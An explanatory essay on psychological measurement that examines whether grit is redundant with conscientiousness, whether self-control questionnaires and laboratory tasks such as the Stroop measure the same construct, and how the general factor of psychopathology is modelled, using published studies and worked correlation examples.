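Grit, like burnout, has been accused of being an old construct under a new name. In *Grit*, Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues (2007) defined it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, which meant keeping up both effort and interest for years despite failures and long stretches without progress. They compared people's answers to a grit questionnaire with several kinds of success: education in two samples of adults (1,545 and 690 people), the grades of 138 Ivy League undergraduates, whether cadets in two classes at the US Military Academy at West Point (1,218 and 1,308 people) stayed on, and rankings in the National Spelling Bee. On average, grit accounted for 4 per cent of the variance in success, equivalent to a correlation of .20.

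The idea soon spread beyond psychology. By 2016 Angela Duckworth had won a MacArthur "genius" grant and published a best-selling book, according to NPR's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016). Education Next's *Much Ado About Grit?* describes widespread interest among US states in counting qualities such as grit when judging school performance.

Conscientiousness is a much older construct than grit. It is one of the "Big Five", the broad dimensions that many psychologists use to describe personality. A conscientious person is organized, responsible and productive. Because the dimension is broad, researchers divide it into narrower traits called facets, which vary between questionnaires.

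Duckworth and her co-authors described grit as an achievement aspect of conscientiousness, but said that it differs from dependability and self-control because a gritty person sticks to the same goals and interests. A student who resists her phone every evening but moves from medicine to law to architecture in three years has plenty of self-control but not much grit. Duckworth (2014) found a precedent in Francis Galton, who in 1869 contrasted "self-denial" in the face of hourly temptations with zeal and the capacity for hard labour.

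### What the questionnaires ask

The grit questionnaire has two parts, perseverance of effort and consistency of interests. The items below come from *New wine in an old bottle?* (Schmidt, Lechner and Danner, 2020) and *The Academic Threat Appraisal Ratio Scale (ATARS)*, a higher education study that used the original 12-item Grit Scale. The conscientiousness items come from the Big Five Inventory–2, which divides conscientiousness into three facets.

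| Construct | Part or facet | Example items |
|---|---|---|
| Grit | Perseverance of effort | "I am a hard worker"; "I have achieved a goal that took years of work" |
| Grit | Consistency of interests | "New projects sometimes distract me from previous ones"; "I often set a goal but later choose to pursue a different one" (agreement lowers the score on both) |
| Conscientiousness | Productiveness | "is efficient, gets things done" |
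| Conscientiousness | Responsibility | "is reliable, can always be counted on" |
| Conscientiousness | Organization | "is systematic, likes to keep things in order" |

Duckworth's definition of grit stresses the long term, but the item "I am a hard worker" doesn't mention time. Someone could truthfully agree with it after one busy month, and it seems closer to "gets things done" than to the definition of grit. The consistency items, however, are about whether a person changes goals, which none of the three conscientiousness examples covers.

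People who call grit redundant may mean that it is identical to conscientiousness, that it is one facet of conscientiousness, or that it predicts little that conscientiousness doesn't. These claims need different evidence, so a study that supports one may not establish the others.

### Duplicate or facet?

In *Much ado about grit*, Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017) pooled 584 results from 88 independent samples, with 66,807 people in all. After correction for measurement error, grit correlated at .84 with conscientiousness, which is the figure critics cite most often. They concluded that grit was little more than conscientiousness under a new name.

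A correlation of .84 is above the .80 that Lawson and Robins associate with "twins". But this correlation is between a narrow trait and a broad one, so it doesn't show that the narrow trait is a duplicate, which would capture the same attribute as the existing measure. The narrow trait could instead be a facet, which captures part of the broader attribute and correlates with the whole because the parts tend to go together. Marks in algebra, for example, correlate strongly with total marks in mathematics, though algebra is only one part of mathematics.

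How high should the correlation be for an ordinary facet? In the data of Schmidt, Lechner and Danner, the three facets of conscientiousness correlate with one another at .91, .71 and .71, or .78 on average, after allowance for measurement error. Imagine a fourth facet that the questionnaire happens to leave out, and suppose that it correlates at .78 with each of the other three. Its correlation with their total would be

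(3 × .78) ÷ √(3 + 6 × .78) = 2.34 ÷ 2.77 = .84

This exactly matches the figure in the meta-analysis, but only by coincidence, since Credé and his co-authors pooled many questionnaires and these three correlations come from one. Still, a genuine facet would also correlate at about .84 with conscientiousness as a whole, so this correlation doesn't show that grit is a duplicate.

Twin research has a similar limitation. In *True Grit and Genetics* (2016), Rimfeld, Kovas and colleagues studied about 4,500 British twins aged 16. Perseverance of effort correlated at .53 with conscientiousness, and the genetic correlation was .86. Researchers estimate a genetic correlation by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's perseverance predicts the other's conscientiousness much better in identical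 pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes probably influence both traits.

Rimfeld and colleagues concluded that perseverance and conscientiousness are "to a large extent the same trait". The correlation of .53 alone is weak support for this, because it means the two scores share only 28 per cent of their variance. Measurement error probably lowers that correlation, but it affects the genetic correlation much less, because random errors in one twin's answers are unrelated to the other twin's answers. Even so, two traits can share genes without being identical. For example, genes that make people more energetic could lead them both to work longer and to keep a tidier room.

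### Grit against the facets of conscientiousness

A better test compares each part of grit with the most similar facet of conscientiousness. Schmidt, Nagy and colleagues (2018) did this in *Same same, but different?* with two samples, 413 people with an average age of 15 and 530 with an average age of 32. They used a questionnaire with many more facets and a three-level model. The model had a general conscientiousness factor at the top, an industriousness factor below it, and whatever was unique to each facet at the bottom.

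Grit as a whole shared nearly 90 per cent of its variance with conscientiousness. Of its two parts, perseverance shared 95 per cent of its variance with the general and industriousness factors together, while consistency shared only 53 per cent and had a further link with the facet of self-discipline. Christian Jarrett, the editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, reports that the researchers recommended dropping some of the redundant labels. They also praised the grit questionnaire, whose four perseverance items in the short version may be among the most efficient measures of industriousness available.

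Schmidt, Lechner and Danner repeated the comparison with 1,224 German adults and the three facets in the table of items above. They used three items for each part of grit and estimated the correlations between the underlying factors, corrected for measurement error.

| | Perseverance of effort | Consistency of interests |
|---|---|---|
| Productiveness | .94 | .73 |
| Responsibility | .80 | .81 |
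| Organization | .52 | .41 |

Before the analysis, the researchers had decided to stop treating two factors as distinct if they correlated at .95, which means they share about 90 per cent of their variance. The correlation between perseverance and productiveness fell just short of this threshold, but it reached .95 in a second model that removed whatever the traits share with organization. The researchers accepted that perseverance is a case of the jangle fallacy. Consistency shared no more than two thirds of its variance with any of the three conscientiousness facets, and they concluded that it reflects something those facets do not capture.

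The .94 correlation between perseverance and productiveness rests on a weak measure of perseverance. The three perseverance items have loadings of .73, .40 and .37, so the factor depends mostly on one of them, and their combined reliability is only .57. Within conscientiousness, productiveness and responsibility correlate at .91, yet psychologists treat them as separate facets. An argument for merging perseverance with productiveness because of the .94 therefore needs to explain why productiveness and responsibility should keep different names.

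Correlations with outside variables give another check.

| | Perseverance | Productiveness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | .12 | .22 | .26 |
| Education | .12 | −.01 | .12 |
| Income | .22 | .17 | .16 |
| Life satisfaction | .30 | .25 | .30 |
| Health | .29 | .21 | .23 |
| Reasoning test | −.02 | −.16 | .11 |
| Knowledge test | .12 | −.08 | .30 |

Lawson and Robins recommend the double-entry correlation as an index of similarity between networks. It is about .63 for perseverance and productiveness, but only about .39 for perseverance and consistency. By this measure, perseverance is more similar to productiveness, a facet of conscientiousness, than to consistency, the other half of grit. A true duplicate would probably score higher than .63, but seven outside variables are few, and chance could account for some of the gaps. The widest gap is on the knowledge test, where neither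 correlation (.12 and −.08) differed reliably from zero.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that grit as a whole is identical to conscientiousness. Perseverance looks very much like an existing facet of conscientiousness, productiveness or industriousness, under another name. Consistency is harder to classify. Schmidt, Lechner and Danner suggest that it may be a part of conscientiousness that existing questionnaires leave out, an addition to the domain, or a mixture that includes something outside it, such as how people choose and manage goals. Ponnock and colleagues (2020) go further and conclude that grit and conscientiousness "are not unique constructs".

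This evidence concerns the existing questionnaire. If a long-term focus sets grit apart, researchers could write items that target it more directly, and those items might prove distinct from productiveness. Schmidt, Lechner and Danner leave this possibility open. Until someone produces such a scale, Kelley's complaint about fearfulness and cowardice applies here too, because the definitions differ but nobody has shown how to measure the difference.

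### Whether the two parts belong together

Grit was originally proposed as a single higher-order trait, expressed in both perseverance and consistency. Credé and colleagues reported that the data did not confirm this structure. Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2018), in *Is grit relevant to well‐being and strengths?*, examined how each part relates to well-being and personality in samples from around the world, and also favoured separating the two parts of grit.

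Duckworth, Patrick Quinn and Eli Tsukayama addressed factor structure in a 2021 reply. Part of the difficulty is that one correlation can't determine two loadings. In the German data, the two parts of grit correlate at .80. A higher-order factor called "grit" can explain this if its loadings on the two parts multiply to .80, so the loadings could be about .89 each, or 1.00 and .80. Even if an analyst sets the loadings equal, the model predicts the same correlation as a model with two related traits and no overall grit.

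No analysis of the two part scores alone could have confirmed the higher-order trait, so the lack of confirmation doesn't refute it. But supporters need some other reason to add the scores together. They could argue that the total is useful even if it combines different things, as a triathlete's finishing time is useful although swimming and cycling are different skills. Duckworth and her co-authors recommended the total score on the ground that it predicted success better than either part. However, Credé and his co-authors found that perseverance alone predicted academic performance better than the total did.

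### How much grit adds to a prediction

Suppose that a college already has applicants' conscientiousness scores and wants to know whether a grit questionnaire would improve its forecast of their grades. It needs to know how much more of the variance in grades the two scores explain together than conscientiousness explains alone. This is called incremental prediction, and it depends on three correlations:

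added variance = (grit's correlation with the outcome − conscientiousness's correlation with the outcome × the correlation between the two)² ÷ (1 − the correlation between the two²)

Suppose conscientiousness correlates with grades at .22, grit correlates with grades at .18, and the two traits correlate with each other at .66. (A corrected correlation of .84 corresponds to an observed one of about .66 if both scales have a reliability of about .79.) If grit were related to grades only through its overlap with conscientiousness, it would correlate with them at .22 × .66, or .145. This leaves .035 of the .18 unexplained. Squaring .035 and dividing by 1 − .66² gives .002, so grit would explain an additional 0.2 percentage points of the variance in grades beyond conscientiousness.

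| Scores in use | Variance in grades explained |
|---|---|
| Grit only | 3.2% |
| Conscientiousness only | 4.8% |
| Both | 5.1% |

The last two rows differ by 0.2 points before rounding. Grit predicts grades almost as well as conscientiousness in this example, but it mostly repeats information the college already has. Adding grit to conscientiousness would raise the correlation with grades from .220 to .225. In a study of 5,000 people, that improvement would still be statistically significant, so a report that grit "significantly predicts grades beyond conscientiousness" could be accurate but of no use to an admissions office.

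The Conversation's *Why a bit of grit won't get children higher grades* reports that in the British twin study, grit explained only an additional 0.5 per cent of the differences in results at GCSE (the national examinations at 16) after the researchers controlled for other personality traits. The meta-analysis similarly found that neither the total grit score nor consistency added to the prediction of academic performance.

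A second measure of the same attribute can improve a prediction, so a positive increment doesn't show that grit is separate from conscientiousness. Two versions of the same questionnaire, each with a reliability of .79 and a correlation of .20 with grades, would correlate at .79 with each other because they measure the same attribute. Adding the second version would still raise the explained variance in grades from 4.0 to 4.5 per cent, because some of the random errors in the two versions cancel out. This increment is as large as the one in the twin study. A small increment also doesn't prove that grit and conscientiousness are the same, because a real facet could have a unique part that is unrelated to examination results but matters for some other outcome.

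### Where grit might predict more

The best evidence for defenders of grit comes from outcomes that involve quitting. *The grit effect* followed candidates through a 24-day selection course for US Army special operations forces. Candidates navigate cross-country with heavy loads and no help from instructors, and about half withdraw voluntarily. Grittier candidates were more likely to finish, even after controlling for general intelligence and physical fitness. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* describes a study in which grit predicted completion of a highly intensive training programme better than cognitive or physical ability did. This appears to be a further West Point study that Duckworth and other colleagues published in 2019.

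These outcomes suit the definition of grit better than school grades do, because finishing a selection course requires staying to the end, while a clever pupil can get good marks without much perseverance. The results give good reason to think that some kind of persistence matters in such settings. They are weaker evidence on whether grit differs from conscientiousness, because the studies compared grit with ability and fitness. A short productiveness questionnaire might have predicted equally well who finished.

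Other studies did measure conscientiousness or a similar trait. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* cites two that followed schoolchildren over several years, one in Finland and one in China. Grit, especially perseverance, predicted achievement after the researchers controlled for earlier achievement and for conscientiousness or self-control. In Germany, Clemens Lechner and colleagues controlled for conscientiousness and still found that people with higher grit scores had higher incomes.

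Schmidt, Lechner and Danner explain how perseverance can improve on a measure of conscientiousness without being a new trait. Most studies of this kind use a short, general measure that mixes hard work with tidiness and reliability, while perseverance concentrates on hard work. An ordinary productiveness scale might have produced the same improvement. Their own study doesn't rule this out. They found that both parts of grit predict education and income beyond organization, but they didn't test whether both do so beyond all three facets of conscientiousness together.

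More recent results are mixed. In *Grit and Chronic Pain*, grit correlated at only .46 with conscientiousness and explained some variance in pain-related outcomes that conscientiousness did not. *Associations of growth mindset, grit, and self-compassion with subjective vitality* reports that in sport, grit has improved the prediction of some performance and well-being outcomes but not others. *The keys to success*, on selection for special forces, still describes grit's contribution beyond classic personality measures as controversial.

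Some researchers already consider it settled that grit is redundant with conscientiousness. *An Embedding-Based Semantic Analysis Approach* uses the pair to test whether a computer comparison of item wording can detect redundant scales, because earlier researchers had called these two redundant. A high similarity score would therefore support the method but would not be independent evidence about grit. The same applies to Wulff and Mata's example.

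Good evidence supports the claim that grit adds little to conscientiousness in predicting school grades. Whether the same is true for finishing a hard course or coping with pain will remain an open question until researchers compare grit with a proper measure of productiveness in the same people.

### Grit as something schools can teach

The two names have also encouraged different expectations. Schmidt, Lechner and Danner note that researchers tend to describe conscientiousness as a domain of personality and grit as a trait that people can develop. If perseverance and productiveness are the same thing, one can't be easier to teach than the other, and a head teacher should be as willing to buy a course in conscientiousness as a course in perseverance.

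In King's College London's *Grit adds little to prediction of academic achievement*, the twin researchers caution that their results don't mean that children can't learn to be grittier or wouldn't benefit from it. A correlation between grit and grades is a poor guide to what a course in grit would achieve. Kevenaar, Dolan and colleagues (2023), in *Self‐control and grit are associated with school performance*, used teachers' ratings of 12-year-old twins from 4,891 Dutch pairs and found that perseverance and school performance are correlated mainly because the same genetic differences affect both. Pupils who already persevere may therefore do well partly for reasons that a course wouldn't change.

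Experiments are more informative. In one, elementary-school children who received lessons in grit did better on a mathematics test two and a half years later. The researchers did not track the children's grit over that time, so the lessons may have worked by changing something else.

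## Self-control questionnaires and laboratory tasks

Psychologists use the name "self-control" for procedures that look nothing alike, unlike grit and conscientiousness, which are two names for sets of questions that look much alike. Some psychologists measure self-control by asking people whether they resist temptation in everyday life. Others use computer tasks that measure, in milliseconds, how well people suppress a wrong response. If the two scores measure different things, applying a finding about one to the other because they share a name is the jingle fallacy.

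### One questionnaire and two tasks

The Self-Control Scale, which June Tangney and colleagues published in 2004, is probably the most common self-control questionnaire. It has 36 statements, or 13 in the short version. Respondents rate how well each statement, such as "I am good at resisting temptation", describes them, usually from 1 to 5. Some statements, such as "I am lazy", count in reverse, so a 2 becomes a 4. A respondent's score is the average of their answers after this reversal.

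The Stroop task presents the names of colours in coloured letters. Saunders, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Reported Self-control is not Meaningfully Associated with Inhibition-related Executive Function*, gave a simple version to 217 students. In each of 576 trials, the student saw the word RED or BLUE in red or blue letters. The student had to ignore the word and press the left arrow key for blue letters or the right arrow key for red ones. Reading is so automatic that the word BLUE in red letters draws people towards the wrong key. The students took 438 milliseconds on average to respond when word and colour matched and 455 when they clashed. Each student's score is the difference between their two averages, and a smaller difference counts as better self-control.

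Another common task measures how quickly people can cancel a response they have already begun. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) had students press one key for a square and another for a circle. On a quarter of the trials, a tone shortly after the shape told them not to press anything. The program lengthened the delay between shape and tone by 50 milliseconds after each successful stop, which made stopping harder, and shortened it by 50 milliseconds after each failure. The delay therefore settled where the student stopped about half the time. If she normally pressed after 500 milliseconds and the delay settled at 260, her stop-signal reaction time, which is the time she needed to stop, was about 240 milliseconds.

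Laboratory tasks such as the Stroop task involve overriding an impulse, as does resisting a second slice of cake. But the Stroop task requires quick responses and involves no temptation, while self-control questionnaires cover behavior like resisting the cake, which doesn't depend on speed.

### How far the measures agree

Duckworth and Kern (2011), in *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures*, pooled 282 samples (33,564 people) in which researchers had used at least two measures of self-control. They sorted the measures into four kinds. Executive function tasks, such as the Stroop and stop-signal tasks, test people's control over their attention and actions. In delay tasks, people choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, or try to hold out for the larger one. The other two kinds are self-report questionnaires and questionnaires completed by someone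 who knows the person, such as a parent or teacher.

| | Executive function tasks | Delay tasks | Self-report | Report by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive function tasks | .15 | .11 | .10 | .14 |
| Delay tasks | | .21 | .15 | .21 |
| Self-report | | | .50 | .48 |
| Report by others | | | | .54 |

Self-report questionnaires and executive function tasks correlate at .10 across 51 samples and 3,922 people. Two different self-report questionnaires correlate five times as strongly with each other. Self-reports also correlate at .48 with reports by others, so the questionnaires measure something that a parent or teacher can see too. Executive function tasks correlate at only .15 with one another, so a person who does well on the Stroop task won't necessarily do well on the others. The label "self-control" may therefore cover more than two constructs.

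Duckworth and Kern concluded that self-control is a coherent construct with several dimensions, based partly on an average correlation of .27. But that average combines correlations of about .50 and about .10, and it would have been higher if researchers had used more questionnaires and lower if they had used more tasks. The kind of measure accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in the correlations, whereas participants' sex and the year of publication each accounted for about 1 per cent or less.

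Saunders and colleagues looked more closely at one questionnaire and two tasks, using five data sets with 2,641 people in all. One data set used the Stroop task and four used the flanker task, in which people report the direction of a central arrow while ignoring the arrows on either side. If the questionnaire and the tasks measured the same thing, people with high questionnaire scores would be less affected by clashing words or arrows, and the correlations would be clearly negative. The pooled correlation was −.03 for speed and −.06 for errors. The data on speed were about eight times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was one. The data on errors were less conclusive, because one way of pooling the studies favoured no correlation and another favoured a very small one. They also excluded about half the people in two of their online samples, mainly for making too many mistakes,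 although they had reached the same conclusion from the first two data sets alone.

The Self-Control Scale was also closely related to scales with other names. Its correlations with conscientiousness ranged from .70 to .79 across the five data sets, or roughly .80 to .92 after correction for measurement error. It therefore has much more in common with conscientiousness than with the tasks that share its name. The scale could be involved in both fallacies, a jingle with the Stroop task and a jangle with conscientiousness.

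In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) gave 522 people on Amazon's crowdwork site 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires, only some of which were meant to measure self-regulation. They define self-regulation, a near-synonym of self-control, as the ability to regulate behaviour in the service of longer-term goals. If the tasks and questionnaires measured the same constructs, a person's scores on one should have predicted their scores on the other. Prediction failed in both directions, so the researchers ran a separate factor analysis for each kind of measure.

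| | Questionnaires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores analysed | 64 | 129 |
| Factors extracted | 12 | 5 |
| Variance in the scores that the factors explain | 58% | 23% |
| The same, after allowing for unreliability | 86% | 68% |
| Variance in life outcomes that the factors predict, on average | 10% | 1% |

Neither analysis produced a single factor that deserved the name "self-control". The closest match among the questionnaires was a pair of neighbouring clusters, one mostly about impulsiveness and the other, which included grit, about long-term goals. The five task factors were about things such as how fast people process information and how cautiously they respond.

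The stop-signal task shows how much a factor's name can depend on the other measures in the battery, even if the task's own data stay the same. Stop-signal reaction time fell on the same factor as estimates of how long people take to perceive a stimulus and make a movement. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that without those estimates, the stopping times would probably have formed their own factor, which researchers would have interpreted as "response inhibition".

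### Tasks that rank people poorly

Perhaps the tasks and questionnaires do measure the same thing, and the tasks simply measure it badly. Hedge and colleagues explain why this could happen even with a task that has worked in laboratories for decades. To an experimenter, a reliable effect is one that appears in nearly everybody, every time. To someone who studies differences between people, a reliable measure is one that ranks people in the same order each time. The share of variance that reflects stable differences is

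reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

Suppose two tasks each slow people down by 60 milliseconds on average, with a random error of 15 milliseconds in each person's score and no general change between sessions. People's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds on the first task and 30 on the second. The reliability of the first is 10² ÷ (10² + 15²), or .31, and that of the second is 30² ÷ (30² + 15²), or .80. An experimenter would prefer the first task, because its scores cluster tightly around 60 and the effect will show up in a small sample. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox. Experimental psychologists have tended to keep the tasks on which people differ least, and other researchers have then used those tasks to study individual differences.

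Subtraction makes the problem worse. In Saunders and colleagues' Stroop data, response times were very reliable on both matching trials (.95) and clashing trials (.93), because some students are consistently quick and others consistently slow. Subtracting one from the other removes this stable difference in speed but keeps the random error from both, so the reliability of the Stroop score was only .52.

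Hedge and colleagues tested about 100 students twice, three weeks apart. The Stroop score had a reliability of .60 in one group and .66 in the other. Stop-signal reaction time, calculated by the method they recommend, had reliabilities of .36 and .49. In the same students, the reliabilities of an impulsiveness questionnaire's scales ranged from .70 to .89. Eisenberg and colleagues also retested 150 of their participants, and Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues published the full results in 2019. Reliability averaged .80 for questionnaires and .45 for tasks.

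These figures can be used to correct Duckworth and Kern's correlations for unreliability. Duckworth and Kern could not do this themselves because most of the studies did not report reliabilities. The .80 is the reliability of an average of two sessions. If the .45 is too, the reliability of a single session would be about .67 for a questionnaire and .29 for a task. The table gives the corrected correlations for both sets of reliabilities.

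| | Observed | Corrected with .80 and .45 | Corrected with .67 and .29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-report questionnaires | .50 | .63 | .75 |
| Two executive function tasks | .15 | .33 | .52 |
| One of each | .10 | .17 | .23 |

Correcting for measurement error raises the correlations between tasks considerably. With the lower reliabilities, two tasks would correlate at about .52, so much of their disagreement could be measurement error. But the corrected correlation between a task and a questionnaire is still no more than .23. For it to reach .50, with a questionnaire reliability of .80, the reliability of the tasks would have to be as low as .05, far below anything Hedge and colleagues found for the Stroop or stop-signal task.

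An individual task can correlate with questionnaires more strongly than the average suggests. In the meta-analysis, the stop-signal task correlated with self-report questionnaires at .17, which rises to between .27 and .32 when corrected using Hedge and colleagues' reliabilities. This estimate is based on only eight samples and 402 people, but it is compatible with a modest link. The Stroop task correlated at .12, or about .17 after correction. Saunders and colleagues made the same kind of correction to their own results and found no correlation above .08. Using the reliabilities from their Stroop study would give about .10 at most, still close to zero.

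The correction also raises some correlations between tasks much more than others. Hedge and colleagues' students did a go/no-go task, in which they pressed a key for most letters but held back for one. Mistakes on this task correlated at .52 with stop-signal reaction time, and at .90 after correction. The Stroop score correlated with stop-signal reaction time at −.06, and at −.11 after correction. Withholding a press and cancelling one may well be nearly the same ability. Psychologists call all three tasks tests of "inhibition", but these data give no evidence that naming the colour of a misleading word draws on that ability too.

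### Why the two kinds of measure disagree

Better tasks would help show how much of the gap comes from faulty measurement. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments with tasks redesigned to encourage people to process the distracting information. A flanker task and a combination of two other tasks each measured differences between people reliably in fewer than 100 trials. Giving these tasks to people who also complete the Self-Control Scale would be a fairer test than most earlier ones. The corrected correlations suggest that the gap would shrink but remain.

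The correction does not remove the effects of method, just as it does not for explicit and implicit prejudice. Self-control could therefore still be a single attribute, with the rest of the variance due to method. Even so, naming either score after that attribute would be misleading. If one shared attribute contributed equally to both kinds of measure, a corrected correlation of .17 would mean that it made up only 17 per cent of the reliable variance in each.

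A more informative explanation is that questionnaires ask about typical conduct, while tasks test maximum performance. A questionnaire asks what someone usually does over months, among friends and alone, when nobody has told her to try. A task records what she can do in half an hour when told to be fast and accurate. People differ in how often they use an ability as well as in how much of it they have.

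On this account, ability should still matter somewhat, because people can't use an ability they lack. Tests have given this prediction little support. In *Inhibition tasks are not associated with self-regulation outcomes in healthy college students*, Von Gunten, Bartholow and Martins (2019) gave 463 undergraduates five inhibition tasks, three self-control questionnaires and questions about 28 life outcomes. Most of the outcomes were related to the questionnaires, but none to the tasks. Perhaps nearly all students can suppress a response well enough for daily life, so small differences in speed don't matter. The tasks might predict more in people with brain injuries or severe addictions, whose ability to stop may be much lower.

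The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tasks, because the outcomes in this study, as in Eisenberg and colleagues' data, were self-reported. A person who drinks heavily may conclude that she must be impulsive and answer the questionnaire accordingly. Her answers would then predict her drinking because they were based on it. Ratings by parents and teachers are less open to this objection and agree well with self-reports, but a parent who has watched a teenager miss deadlines is also summarising past behaviour. Questionnaires may therefore record behaviour well without showing what causes it.

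There is also evidence that the questionnaires measure something other than the suppression of impulses. Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, reanalysed four studies that had questioned 559 people during their daily lives, on 32,049 occasions. People with high self-control scores had fewer desires that conflicted with their goals, and they chose more selectively which desires to follow. For example, someone who keeps no biscuits in the house doesn't have to resist them there. People can't avoid conflict this way in the Stroop task, because the program presents it to them.

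If that is right, a task with real temptations should agree better with the questionnaires. *Decomposing Self-Control* tested a task that exposed people to unpleasantness, temptation and distraction. Its total score correlated only weakly with self-reported self-control, at .19, and the temptation part seemed to account for most of this. Conventional tasks in the same study, including the Stroop, showed no significant relation to self-reported self-control. The sample was small, with fewer than 130 people in the main analyses.

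*Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?*, a review of the wider evidence, concludes that unreliability and poor validity do not fully explain the weak agreement between ratings and tasks, and that the two assess different aspects of control. This seems the best reading, partly because ratings measure typical conduct while tasks measure maximum performance. The evidence for a jingle fallacy is strong when the Self-Control Scale is compared with the Stroop or flanker task. It is weaker for the stop-signal task, which few studies have compared with questionnaires, and for delay tasks, which agree slightly better with reports by others.

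### Applying a result from one measure to the other

People who score low on self-control questionnaires tend to have worse health and finances and more criminal convictions, which makes self-control an attractive target for schools and governments. But some researchers test whether a self-control programme works by giving children executive function tasks. A head teacher could read that self-control predicts health and income, then that a computer game improves self-control, and buy the game. The first finding would come from questionnaires and the second from something like the Stroop task.

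Suppose the game improves task scores by half a standard deviation. Suppose also, generously, that the corrected correlation of .17 arises entirely because better task performance improves everyday conduct. Conduct would then improve by .5 × .17, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If conduct correlates at .30 with school marks, and that correlation is also entirely causal, marks would rise by less than .03 of a standard deviation. No school would notice a gain that small, and the time spent on the game could have been used for teaching.

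The same mistake can harm individuals. A clinic that used the stop-signal task to decide which patients were likely to relapse might send home someone with quick reactions and a chaotic life. Conversely, a teacher might conclude from a poor self-control rating that a pupil's brain is bad at inhibiting responses, when the pupil has no quiet place to do homework. In *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures…*, Saunders, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2022) followed people over time and found that common laboratory measures, both neural and behavioural, did not predict how well participants pursued their goals.

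Even if questionnaire and task scores correlate only weakly across people, something that changes a single person could still affect both scores. A sleepless night, for example, may slow someone's responses on the stop-signal task and also weaken their resolve the next morning. But a researcher who claims this has to measure both, because the shared label "self-control" is not evidence that they change together.

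### Whether a better definition would help

Psychologists already define "self-control" in similar ways, but their measures of it can correlate weakly. Tangney and colleagues designed their scale to measure the ability to override inner responses and interrupt unwanted behaviour, and other researchers describe the Stroop task in nearly the same words. Duckworth and Kern adopted a definition that covers every measure in their meta-analysis: the voluntary governing of oneself in the service of personally valued goals and standards. Self-report questionnaires and executive function tasks nevertheless correlate at only .10. The definition is broad enough to fit both procedures, so agreeing on it doesn't show whether people who score high on one will score high on the other.

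If self-control were defined more strictly, as suppressing impulses, the Self-Control Scale would need a new name, though it would still predict people's health. Calling the tasks "executive function" and keeping "self-control" for questionnaires would not solve the problem either, because there are also questionnaires of executive function. *Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life* reports that one of these correlated at −.78 with a short self-control questionnaire (the sign is negative because it counts deficits). Its correlations with five laboratory measures of executive function were all smaller than .09. The new label would therefore repeat the jingle between tasks and questionnaires and add a jangle between the two questionnaires.

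Research on schoolchildren has the same problem. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation*, a 2026 study of German primary-school pupils with nearly the same title as Eisenberg and colleagues' article, notes that the field has no common definition of self-regulation and describes both jingles and jangles among its components. The study assumes that executive functions underlie more complex skills such as planning. That assumption is reasonable for children, whose abilities are still developing, but the results from adults suggest that researchers should test it.

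Wortha, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education*, divide the field into four research traditions rather than choosing one definition. The traditions explain self-regulation by lasting dispositions, limited mental resources, motivation, or the strategies that learners use. Self-control questionnaires mostly belong to the dispositional tradition, and the Stroop task to the one based on limited mental resources. Borrowing from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, they propose judging each tradition by whether it keeps producing new, testable predictions rather than by whether everyone accepts its concepts. They still think definitions matter in places. For example, they suggest that a narrow meaning of "self-regulated learning" might be preferable, covering only the cycle of planning, carrying out, monitoring and adapting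 one's learning.

Their standard is useful because a research tradition can fail to meet it. The idea that better response inhibition leads to a better-regulated life makes a clear prediction, which can be tested without first agreeing on what "self-control" means. The prediction failed for all 28 outcomes among the students Von Gunten and colleagues studied.

Wortha and colleagues also consider jingle fallacies easier to deal with than jangle fallacies, because researchers can divide a mixed construct into more precise ones. For self-control, the first division is easy because questionnaires and tasks separate clearly, but dividing up the tasks is harder while their reliabilities are low. In the meantime, researchers can name the score they used. An article called "Stroop interference and school marks" would attract fewer readers than "Self-control and school marks", but it would also be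 less likely to lead a head teacher to buy a computer game.

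## The general factor of psychopathology

Someone who has depression, drug misuse or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is more likely than other people to have another of the three, even though they look very different. Pettersson (2025) reports in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* that roughly half of those who meet the criteria for one psychiatric diagnosis also meet them for a second. Because nearly all disorders correlate positively, researchers can extract a single factor on which all of them load. They call it the general factor of psychopathology (mental disorder in general), or "p".

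There is no standard test of p, whereas anyone who doubts the names "grit" and "self-control" can read the questionnaire or try the task used to measure them. Each research team calculates a factor from the symptoms or diagnoses it has recorded, using a model of its choice, and calls the result "p". Readers who assume from the shared name that these factors are all the same thing may be committing the jingle fallacy. Some critics also suspect a jangle fallacy, in which "p" is an impressive name for the number of symptoms a person has.

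### Bifactor and higher-order models

In a bifactor model, every symptom or diagnosis loads on both the general factor, p, and a specific factor for its group. The specific factors are usually uncorrelated with p and with each other. The loadings below come from *Exploring the genetic etiology across the continuum of the general psychopathology factor*, a Swedish study of ten diagnoses. "Internalizing" disorders, such as depression, mainly affect how a person feels.

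| Diagnosis | General factor (p) | Internalizing | Substance misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | .68 | .62 | .02 |
| Eating disorder | .35 | .56 | −.09 |
| Drug misuse | .68 | .13 | .60 |
| Alcohol abuse | .47 | .14 | .42 |

Multiplying the loadings and adding the products, as with the six questionnaire items earlier, gives a predicted correlation of about .58 between depression and eating disorder and about .55 between depression and drug misuse. The correlations are similar, but p contributes .24 to the first and .46 to the second. Depression and eating disorder correlate mostly because both are internalizing.

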